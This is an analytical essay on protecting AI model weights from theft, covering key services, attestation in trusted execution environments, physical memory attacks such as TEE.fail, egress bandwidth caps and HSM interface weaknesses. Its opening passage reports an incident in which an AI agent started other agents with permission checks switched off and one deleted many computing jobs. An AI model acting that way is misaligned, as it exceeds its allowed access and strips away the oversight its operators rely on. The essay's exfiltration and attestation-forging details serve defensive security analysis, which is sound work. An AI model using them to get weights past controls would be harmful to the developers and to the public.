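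Logs help only with the activity they record. In an incident that rud.is recounts from the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletion, and it has no record to confirm its belief that the agent made a mistake. A thief who copied a data key would not cause this kind of visible damage.

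Starting at Level 2, RAND asks developers to record every sensitive interaction in a system that allows writing but not editing, so that an intruder with administrative rights can't erase the evidence. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets a broader goal of keeping centralised records of all the company's critical AI development activities by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for concerning behaviour by employees, other AI systems and intruders.

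### One hostile call among 2,000

In a hypothetical deployment, a developer runs one model on 2,000 servers, each of which restarts once a day and unwraps the data key once. A thief's single request would be one of 2,001 that day, or about 0.05% of the traffic.

The developer won't notice the theft from the number of decryption calls, because a thief who wants one checkpoint needs only one call. If restarts varied at random, the daily total would typically move up or down by about 45, so a thief would have to make well over 100 extra calls in a day to stand out.

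The details of each call are more informative. The table assumes that every server has a known address and that the developer compares the KMS log with a separate record of server restarts.

| What the attacker does | Unwrap calls that day | What looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen credential from a rented server | 2,001 | One call from an unknown address |
| Makes an extra call from a compromised server | 2,001 | One server with two unwraps and one restart |
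| Copies the data key during a normal load | 2,000 | Nothing |
| Reads the weights from a server's memory | 2,000 | Nothing |

A developer who checks the source addresses of KMS calls could catch a stolen credential at its first use, but a network rule that rejected the call would be better, since the thief has the data key as soon as the KMS replies. The extra call from a compromised server is harder to catch, because the attacker can crash the service and let it restart, which makes the second unwrap look routine.

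Looser rules produce too many alerts. If an automated detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 legitimate calls, the security team would receive two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, and might have one real theft to find among them.

Requiring a second person to approve each unwrap would stop a thief who had only the service's credential, provided the approver could tell the thief's request from the rest. But at one minute each, 2,000 approvals a day would take 33 hours, more than four people's full-time work, and almost every request would look the same. A developer could reasonably require approval only for requests from new addresses and let known servers start without it. An attacker who compromised a known server would then never need approval, and the developer would have to find them through traces on the machine or in the traffic that carries the weights away.

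## The case for releasing keys only to verified code

Advocates of verified code want the KMS to check both the credential and the program making the request. The KMS would release a data key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running developer-approved code, and it would encrypt the reply so that only that environment could read it. An attacker would then be unable to obtain the key with a stolen credential alone.

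A TEE encrypts its memory and disables the debugging tools that could expose a running program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, which is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. NVIDIA offers a similar mode on its AI accelerators (GPUs) from the H100 onwards. These technologies are known as confidential computing. A server that runs a large model needs protection on both the main processor and the GPU, because the weights usually pass through the processor and then stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs.

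### How the key reaches the program

Attestation relies on a measurement, a short fingerprint that the hardware computes from a piece of software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. For the developer with the 1 TB checkpoint, a load would go like this:

1. The developer builds the program that loads the model and adds its measurement to the policy on the root key.
2. An inference server starts the program in a TEE, and the processor measures the software inside.
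3. The program asks the key service for a challenge, a random number that works only once. It also creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one that others can use to encrypt messages to it and a private one that stays inside the TEE.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the challenge and the public key. The GPU signs a statement about its own condition.
5. The key service checks both statements.
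6. If they pass, the service unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the program's public key.
7. The program decrypts the data key inside the TEE and then decrypts the checkpoint.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe most of this sequence in their white paper. The challenge and the GPU's part follow a scheme that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

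In step 5, the service follows the chain of certificates from the key that signed the statement back to the chip's manufacturer, and checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them. It then verifies the signature and checks that the challenge is the one it issued and that the measurement is on the approved list.

The GPU needs its own checks, which *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA's H100 generation. Each time the GPU boots, it generates a signing key, which a permanent identity key built into the device certifies. The verifier traces both keys back to NVIDIA and checks an NVIDIA service for revocations. The GPU's statement also identifies its driver and firmware, so the verifier can download NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions. If every measurement matches, the verifier treats the GPU as genuine and correctly configured.

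All these messages may pass through software on the host server, which an intruder might control. The intruder could block them and stop the model from loading, but would gain little else. Replaying an old statement fails because it contains the wrong challenge, and swapping in another public key breaks the signature. A modified loading program has a different measurement, and the reply in step 6 is useless without the private key. Even with administrator rights on the host, an intruder would find the weights encrypted in memory, whereas on an ordinary server they would be readable.

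### Attestation as a condition in a cloud KMS

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, some cloud KMSs already support policies that allow decryption only for requests from an approved TEE, so a developer doesn't have to build the key service. The policy in the running example would still name the inference service's role but also require a particular measurement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer TEEs that can produce the necessary statements.

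Having the cloud provider's key management service (KMS) enforce the attestation condition is the most convenient arrangement, but whoever controls the cloud account can change the key's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the root key that protects them, and edits its policy to remove the attestation condition and grant decryption access. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the KMS.

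A developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, where an attacker in the cloud account can't edit the policy. The developer then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and write code that validates attestation statements correctly. A mistake in that code could be as damaging as a badly written policy. If the service checked signatures incorrectly, for example, an attacker could pass off a malicious program as the approved one.

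The key service can also run inside the same TEE as the model, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some TEEs have no permanent storage. A key service there would have to run continuously with its keys in encrypted memory, and would lose them if it restarted.

For particularly dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load weights. This would suit a model that a few researchers load once a week, but if 2,000 servers restarted every day, the KMS would have to stay connected almost constantly.

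### What RAND asks for at Level 4

RAND includes confidential computing in Security Level 4, which covers attacks by leading state-sponsored groups. In 2024 it described the technology in GPUs as nascent and possibly not ready for production, but included it "because of an overwhelming consensus by experts". The requirement applies only when the technology is available, and it has three conditions:

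- The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
- The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and be the only place that stores it.
- The TEE must run only signed code that someone has audited in advance, and the code must output nothing except the model's responses.

The second condition rules out the arrangement described so far, in which a root key in an outside HSM wraps the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that models at Levels 4 and 5 effectively need the key service inside the TEE. No one could meet RAND's first condition in 2024, because no GPU's confidential mode protected against physical attacks.

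The HSM-like devices that RAND proposes for Level 5 would not release a key at all. Each device would store the weights inside its TEE and perform only inference and limited fine-tuning. The hardware would enforce those limits, so even validly signed code couldn't make the device output the weights. The devices would protect a whole model the way HSMs were originally meant to protect a 32-byte key.

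### Four designs and how far they have got

The June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles, not a finished product. The central component is a generic loader, a program that can fetch, decrypt and run any model. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can show its source code to anyone, and it shouldn't need frequent changes. The white paper assumes that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the TEE.

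*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) applies the idea to Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a cluster of servers. Companies often rent Kubernetes from a cloud provider, which runs the control plane, the part that decides which programs run on which servers. The control plane can't attest itself, so C8s doesn't trust it. Software inside the TEE checks every program against a signed list and rejects any that isn't on it, even if the control plane orders it to run. A key service, also in a TEE, releases keys only to programs that pass attestation. The keys never go into environment variables or Kubernetes' own secret store, which addresses part of Hurst's complaint about credentials left on servers.

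C8s comes from the company Confidential.ai, which has a reference implementation. The company has left the details of its attested build system to a later publication. That system matters because a measurement proves little unless someone can connect it to source code they have read.

EnclaveX, from TU Dresden and the companies Scontain and STACKIT Cloud, addresses a weakness in attesting a whole virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside the protected machine, with full control over it. The attestation remains valid because this changes nothing that the hardware measured at startup. EnclaveX therefore releases keys to the individual application. A module in the machine's operating system measures the application while it runs and signs the result, which a separate key service checks before sending any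 secrets. The module also blocks memory dumps, which would otherwise let the administrator copy the application's memory. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, these protections added no measurable delay beyond that of the protected machine itself.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for developers who hand their weights to customers. If a bank or government insists on running a model on its own servers, the developer has only a contract to prevent copying. Under the manifest, which is an open standard, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves it meets conditions the developer has signed. The developer can later withdraw access, but cannot revoke a data key that has already leaked.

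Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key service and the model's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works, but a developer still has to test the hardware. OPAQUE calls the release a developer preview.

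### What it costs to run

The H200 tests also show why developers might hesitate. Schambach and colleagues found that throughput was 62.8% lower than on an unprotected server when handling one request at a time, and 35.0% lower when handling 64 at once. The delay before the first word of an answer rose by 11% to 38%, with the smallest increase for the longest prompts.

Newer measurements are far better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared each workload with protection on and off, using the same eight-GPU B200 server and the same disks. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while unmodified standard software lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%.

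Most of the loss comes from communication, since the GPU calculates as fast as before. Every command from the main processor to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which raises the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with roughly 181 commands per step of text generation, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid then recorded the whole step as a single reusable batch of commands, the ratio fell to 1.04. Batching probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since Schambach and colleagues used a standard inference server, but the GPUs also differ.

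Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because the hardware encrypts it with a roughly constant overhead per byte. A model spread over four GPUs lost about 1.5% of its performance, and the same model over eight lost about 3%.

A developer with 2,000 servers would need about 60 more to make up a 3% loss and more than 1,000 more to make up a 35% loss. Few companies would add that many to defend against a theft that may never happen.

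Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they cite a similar result from NVIDIA. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes. In their data, the encrypted link carries about 10 GB a second to each GPU, so transferring a 1 TB checkpoint split across eight GPUs would take at least 12.5 seconds. That is a small fraction of the time the CryptoTensors prototype would need to decrypt the file.

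### Verified code can still have bugs

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved loader has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands inside the TEE, the attacker can read the weights there or request the data key again. The measurement would probably still match, because the hardware took it when the software started. Asad, McClurg and Andrade say C8s cannot protect against application bugs.

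An inference program gives attackers many places to look for flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the code that parses users' inputs, the Linux kernel, and large libraries such as PyTorch, which many AI programs use. Programs inside the TEE that contact outside services are also exposed, because an attacker on the host can impersonate those services and send malformed replies.

Defenders reply that a loader can be much smaller than an ordinary server's software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system image, adding only the libraries the program needs and auditing the result. Because the loader is generic, one careful audit can cover many models. This reply is reasonable for the code that fetches and decrypts the weights, but the code that runs a large model efficiently across many GPUs is harder to keep small.

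If the developer deploys a fix for a serious bug in the loader but leaves the old version's measurement in the key policy, an attacker can start the old loader in a genuine TEE, pass attestation and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE) and consider it potentially devastating. The developer can prevent it by deleting the old measurement promptly. But during an upgrade the policy needs both measurements, or servers that restart with the old loader will fail to load the model.

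An attacker might not need a bug to steal the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns of composition attacks, which extract the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. The draft standard, which describes what a developer would need to resist the most capable states, finds no mechanism in current accelerators that prevents these attacks, but suggests two approaches. The hardware could attest the order of operations as well as the code, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the developer could merge each workload into a few fixed programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help but might complicate daily work.

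An attacker inside the verified program still has to move the weights off the server, where limits on outgoing data may stop them.

### Whoever approves the measurements

The KMS enforces a list of measurements, so the people who can change that list decide which programs get the key. In C8s, that power belongs to whoever can sign the list of permitted programs, and under OPAQUE's standard, to whoever signs the developer's conditions. A thief who obtains one of these signing keys or administrator accounts can approve a program that prints the data key, and every check in the exchange will succeed.

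The people who build the program have nearly as much power. A reviewer reads source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program, and a compromised build system could add malicious code during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects individual programs. The speakers showed that the setup process downloaded build tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

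The white paper's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. Two people can then compile the loader separately and compare the results. If the files match, an attacker would have had to compromise both machines to tamper with the loader undetected. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into a TEE image. If that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but this takes more effort and leaves more room for error.

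I think the defenders of verified code have the stronger argument on this objection, because approvals become rare enough for people to take them seriously.

A second person can't approve 2,000 unwraps a day but could review changes to the loader, which might happen once a week. Two engineers could each rebuild the new version, compare the measurements and read the changes. RAND also wants Level 4 developers to wait at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that handles weights, so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't push one through overnight. That delay is usually acceptable for a software update, though not for the inference service's data key requests.

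The approval rule has to cover the key policy as well as the code. Otherwise, a single administrator could remove the attestation condition without changing the loader.

### The GPU depends on the processor beside it

Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, for memory isolation and code verification. An attacker who breaks that TEE can therefore undermine the GPU's protection without finding any flaw in the GPU.

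The draft standard asks for accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever software the host runs. Each would have its own secure storage for keys and an identity fixed during manufacture. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. Ascend-CC shows that researchers can design such a system, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip features take years to develop and that developers can't influence a design once it is finished. Until such chips are available, a developer using Blackwell has to trust two manufacturers.

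### Physical attacks on memory

In September and October 2025, researchers announced three attacks that bypass TEEs with cheap hardware fitted to a server's memory. A TEE encrypts what it writes to memory, but the encrypted data still travels between the processor and separate memory chips.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the key an SGX server uses to sign its attestation statements. According to SC Media, the extraction takes 45 minutes. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack in which its researchers and British colleagues extracted protected data using a module that cost less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM works against both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some of the same researchers had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with $10 of equipment.

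WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team extended the approach to DDR5, which the latest servers use, in an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), but the team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

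| Attack | Memory | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | An Intel SGX server's attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Protected data from Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | An Intel server's attestation credentials, and signing keys from inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail does the most damage to attestation. After the attack, the researchers could sign false statements about any program on any computer, even though the Intel server they attacked was fully updated and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that an attacker could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections". They presented a genuine statement from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU itself. This worked because they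 could already forge the processor's part.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes. The server doesn't have to belong to the developer, so an attacker could buy one, extract its key in private and sign a statement that claims to come from the approved loader. The key service would find a valid signature and the right measurement, then encrypt the data key to the attacker. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is authorised or extracted. The manufacturer can revoke an extracted key, but only after learning that it was extracted.

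A thief would still need the inference service's credential if the policy requires one, which is a good reason to keep the credential checks after adding attestation.

### How the manufacturers and designers responded

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix with a microcode update (a software patch for the processor). They expect attacks of this kind to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

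The designs from 2026 handle this differently. Asad, McClurg and Andrade name TEE.fail and Battering RAM but exclude physical attacks. C8s assumes that the company housing the servers won't tamper with the hardware, but treats that company's software and administrators as untrusted. This distinction makes sense because the more common threats are remote intruders and rogue administrators, who can't attach a device to a memory slot. The assumption is less safe against a government that could order a data centre to cooperate.

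EnclaveX assumes a stronger attacker, one who can physically probe memory, but Schambach and colleagues tested it on a server with Intel Xeon 6900-series processors, which belong to the Xeon 6 family on Intel's list. Unless the developer adds other protection, the design doesn't appear to withstand that attacker.

Some attacks need only software. A timeline on Hurst's blog, Unmitigated Risk, includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on SEV-SNP, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode, which allowed malicious updates to load. Manufacturers can often patch software flaws, and a key service can then refuse any server whose attestation shows it lacks the patch. This doesn't stop TEE.fail, which succeeded on a fully updated machine.

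Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some operators of TEE networks have started to adopt. One verifies that a server is in a known, physically secure data centre. The other is stricter and accepts attestation only from a list of individual processors. The stricter defence would suit the developer in the example, who already knows which 2,000 servers should load the model. A key extracted from a thief's own server would then fail the check, so the thief would have to reach one of the listed machines.

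## The case for limiting what can leave after decryption

An egress limit caps how much data may leave the systems that hold readable weights. Supporters of these limits assume that a hardware security module will eventually unwrap a key for the wrong party. An engineer may approve a faulty loader, or a thief may forge an attestation with a key from a second-hand server. The limit slows thieves and legitimate users equally, so it works without distinguishing between them.

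The defence depends on how large the weights are relative to how fast data can leave. A 10-gigabit network link can transfer the 1 TB checkpoint in about 13 minutes. At 400 KB an hour, the same transfer would take 285 years.

### The three interfaces RAND allows

At Level 3, RAND bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. They must instead use an interface that meets at least one of three constraints.

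Under the reviewed-functions option, the security team certifies a small set of functions as hard to abuse. For ordinary inference, a function takes text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), trusted researchers get two functions. One runs inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other takes gradients (the corrections that training computes) for the final layer and returns the gradients for the inputs.

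Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. A short script could collect every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors), because they could easily use it to extract the weights.

The second option lets researchers run any code they like in an environment that caps total output at, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND describes a server with one connection that only accepts code and data and another that returns results at up to 400 KB an hour. It estimates that a person reads at most about 100 bits a second, which is about a ninth of that rate. Alternatively, each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts.

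The third is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code and see unlimited output, but only on computers with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring electronic devices. This relies on people being able to take out very little in memory or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more and is harder to scale.

Many current workflows meet none of the three constraints. RAND gives the example of popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of a model's internal calculations. These tools need full access to the weights.

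### How long a cap holds

Under a cap of 400 KB an hour, about 3.5 GB can leave in a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. RAND doubts that even 1% of a model's weights would be meaningfully useful to a thief, though it warns that this assessment may change.

The monthly quotas are much looser. Fifty accounts with 1 GB each can take out 50 GB a month, or 1 TB in 20 months. If all 100 people RAND allows this kind of access had the same quota, 1 TB would take 10 months.

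A thief doesn't need the full terabyte either. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy no more than that. Many models also use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. A quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore tells developers to treat the useful size as at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. If a tenth is enough, the 50 accounts could remove a useful copy in two months.

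If the 1 TB checkpoint stores 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 GB. A quarter of that copy is 62.5 GB, or a sixteenth of the original, so a tenth is not especially pessimistic. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 would save only about 10%, because its files already use little more than half a byte per parameter.

The table applies RAND's example limits to a 1 TB model.

| Limit | Data out per year | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 100 GB |
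|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (Level 3) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (Level 4) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts (Level 3) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| 50 GB a month from an isolated network (Level 5) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The last limit is stricter than it looks, because several people have to review and approve everything that leaves, including paper documents. RAND also wants the data carried on media that can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, which would be 10 GB for this model.

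The quotas break the 1% rule by a factor of 60, so a developer can't adopt both examples as written. At 1 GB a month, a single compromised account would need more than eight years to move 100 GB, but nine accounts could do it within a year. An intruder who could create new accounts would not need to compromise any existing ones.

It makes more sense to set the total first and then divide it among the accounts. Suppose the developer assumes that 100 GB would be useful to a thief and wants a theft to take at least three years, by which time a better model will probably have replaced this one. The 50 accounts together could then send out 33 GB a year, or about 55 MB a month each. That is one-eighteenth of RAND's quota, but still plenty for reading. Someone who read model output at 100 bits a second for 160 hours a month would get through only 7.2 MB.

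The developer must also decide whether the cap applies to each account or to the whole server. If each of the 50 accounts could send out 400 KB an hour, 100 GB could leave in about seven months.

### Building the cap into hardware

An intruder who controls the software that enforces a quota can raise the quota. At Level 4, RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through low-bandwidth cables. This limit covers every connection between the protected systems and the outside world, whereas the Level 3 cap applies only to some interfaces. RAND gives 5% of the weights per year as an example and says more research is needed to set the figure accurately.

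RAND also asks developers at this level to test the barrier by placing software inside the protected systems that continually tries to copy itself out and contact an internet address, and by having a team look for routes the software would miss.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (March 2026) describes a network with no external connections. Systems that need direct access to the weights sit in isolated areas of this network called weight enclaves. Training, inference, fine-tuning and some interpretability research take place inside the enclaves, where only signed and approved code may run. Other research, including experiments run by AI models, stays in the wider network.

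Each enclave has a physical bandwidth limit at its boundary. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even if every other control fails and nobody notices the theft. Traffic monitoring and checks for hidden data supplement the limit.

Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Data too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list among their main open questions. They speculate that some kinds of training might still be possible if sites exchanged updates once a day on physical media. Their draft does not specify the bandwidth limit, which would be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker.

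### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its weights. The company wanted limits low enough that a thief who had already compromised a large part of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Security systems could then block the suspicious traffic. This was a more modest aim than a cap that would prevent theft without detection or a response.

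The accompanying report calls the controls experimental. Anthropic says that introducing them forced it to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. The report says Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

A year later, in a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not focus on matching physical security, so they are better evidence of how much isolation reduces productivity than of how secure it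 is.

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the public roadmap gives a figure for the limits, so outsiders can't do the calculations in the table for Anthropic's models. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections.

### When the traffic is as large as the model

Caps work well only if legitimate traffic is small compared with the weights. A popular service may not meet that condition.

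Suppose each of the developer's 2,000 servers generates 1,000 tokens a second and each token is about four bytes of text. Together the servers send out 8 MB a second, enough to equal the size of the checkpoint every 35 hours. RAND's Level 4 example, a limit of 5% of the checkpoint a year, would allow 1.6 KB a second, or about 400 tokens, which is less than half the output of one server.

Capping each server separately comes closer to working, because each would need to send only two and a half times its limit, and compressing the text might bring it under. But the servers run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can probably exploit it in all of them. At 50 GB a year each, 2,000 servers could together send 100 GB in under nine hours.

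The developer can restrict the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Weights sent out as answers would look like gibberish unless the thief disguised them, and disguising them reduces how much data each answer can carry. At Level 3, RAND asks developers to watch for large amounts of unreadable output and to add up anomalies across all users, so that a thief can't avoid detection by spreading the data over many accounts.

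It also recommends a limit on inferences per credential, and estimates that extracting all the weights at 100 tokens a second would probably take months. But if each token could carry two bytes of stolen data, extracting 100 GB through one credential would take about 16 years. A thief with 1,000 customer accounts and control of the servers could do it in about six days.

Inference verification might stop an attacker from sending out weights in place of model outputs. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. The company's stated aim is to protect output integrity, not to stop theft, but a server that replaced the model's answers with pieces of the weights should fail the check, provided the attacker doesn't also control the checker.

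Thiergart and colleagues avoid most of the problem by excluding public services. Their draft is mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research, where they expect a model's value to come increasingly from internal work. For outputs that still have to cross the boundary, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results inside the enclave, or releasing only a plan that less capable models can carry out. They say the cap assumes models "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that developers need other controls if this is false. By the figures above, the assumption is false for a busy public chatbot.

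A quota also protects small models less well. With a total limit of 50 GB a month, an attacker could take a 50 GB model in three days if a 5 GB version were still useful. RAND accepts that rate limits may "cease to be tenable" if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. The developer could tighten the cap in proportion, but people would still need to read as much output as before.

The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about rate limits. Some considered them an incredibly useful tool that developers could adopt without much effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

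Part of the disagreement may come from people having different kinds of work in mind. Someone who studies a model's answers would hardly notice a quota of 1 GB a month. An interpretability researcher might want to export the model's internal values. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers, those values take up 2 MB per token, so a single 500-token prompt would use up the month's quota. The researcher could do the analysis inside the boundary and export only the findings, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, but would have to rebuild their tools to run there.

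The cap therefore seems well suited to a model that a lab keeps for its own research. For a model with millions of users, it can still close outbound channels that customers don't use, such as file transfers and administrators' connections, while the developer relies on other checks for the model's answers.

### A data key fits through any cap

An egress limit of 400 KB an hour does not keep a data key inside, because the key's 32 bytes can leave in about 0.3 seconds. The isolated room does not either, because a visitor could copy the key onto paper.

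If the encrypted checkpoint is in ordinary cloud storage outside the capped systems, a thief can download it at full speed and decrypt it on their own hardware. A developer who expects the controls on unwrapping to fail therefore has to keep the encrypted file behind the cap too.

A stolen credential is much less useful if the encrypted weights file stays inside the boundary. A thief who calls the KMS from a rented server may still receive the data key, but has nothing to decrypt until the terabyte file has been copied out. That transfer is also slower because encrypted data hardly compresses. An intruder inside the boundary can read the decrypted weights and compress them before sending them out, so the developer should base the cap on the compressed size.

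Keeping the file inside requires keeping every copy inside, including backups and the copies that supply servers in other regions. Those copies must have been kept inside from the start, because a data key stolen today will decrypt an encrypted copy that leaked last year.

Sending the 1 TB checkpoint to a new data centre over a connection capped at 50 GB a month would take 20 months, so the developer would have to make an exception and send it on an encrypted drive. In transit, the encrypted file is outside the boundary, and a thief who stole the drive would need only the 32-byte data key to decrypt the weights. The developer could reduce this risk by using a fresh data key for each drive and destroying the key on arrival.

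The data key can also be harder to reach. Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that keep their keys where the host server can't read them. An intruder who controlled the server would then have no readable data key to send out, but might look for a way to make the accelerator release the weights.

### RAND's device for machine learning

The HSM-like device that RAND proposes for Level 5 would hold the weights themselves and offer only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND wants the hardware to restrict the loss function and other fine-tuning settings so that nobody could extract the weights within the number of requests a device would normally receive in its lifetime. This is a kind of egress limit that depends on both how many bytes leave and how much each answer reveals about the weights.

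RAND bases the idea on the root keys of certificate authorities, which are extremely sensitive but must be used to serve requests at scale. It considers the device far more robust than its other proposals. Staff could use the weights only through a few fixed operations, and a configuration mistake would be less likely to expose the weights. The enclosure would have to resist advanced physical attacks. RAND asks for Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, although the standard has only four levels, and adds that conforming to the standard may not be enough.

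With such a device, the developer would no longer send a readable data key to a server, so a thief with a stolen credential could not get a whole checkpoint from one request, but could still query the model. RAND notes that the device does not protect against abuse of legitimate interfaces, and recommends separate measures such as adding small amounts of noise to outputs and making the duration of each calculation independent of the weights' values.

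In 2024, RAND knew of no implementation of such a device. A large model runs across many accelerators, so the devices would need to exchange data efficiently and fit closely into the systems used for inference. Developers would also need a safe way to copy weights from one device to another when demand grew. If the device couldn't handle the original training, RAND proposed that the developer train the model on a completely isolated network, load the weights into devices there, and allow no other storage to leave.

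## Whether the module's own interface can give up the key

The hardware view depends on the root key staying inside the HSM. Since the early 1990s, researchers have found ways to get keys out of such devices, mostly by sending permitted commands in combinations the designers had not expected. These attacks go through the device's interface, the set of commands it accepts from outside programs, so an attacker doesn't have to open the case.

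### Using a key and copying it

A thief who extracts the key no longer needs the HSM, but one who uses the HSM as a decryption oracle still does. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) compares this to the difference between cloning a smartcard that opens a building and borrowing it.

Focardi and Luccio accept that anyone with access to the HSM's interface can decrypt whatever its keys have encrypted. They describe the barrier to copying those keys as "the only extra layer of protection" the hardware provides, so it is important to know how well that barrier works.

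### A key that can both wrap and decrypt

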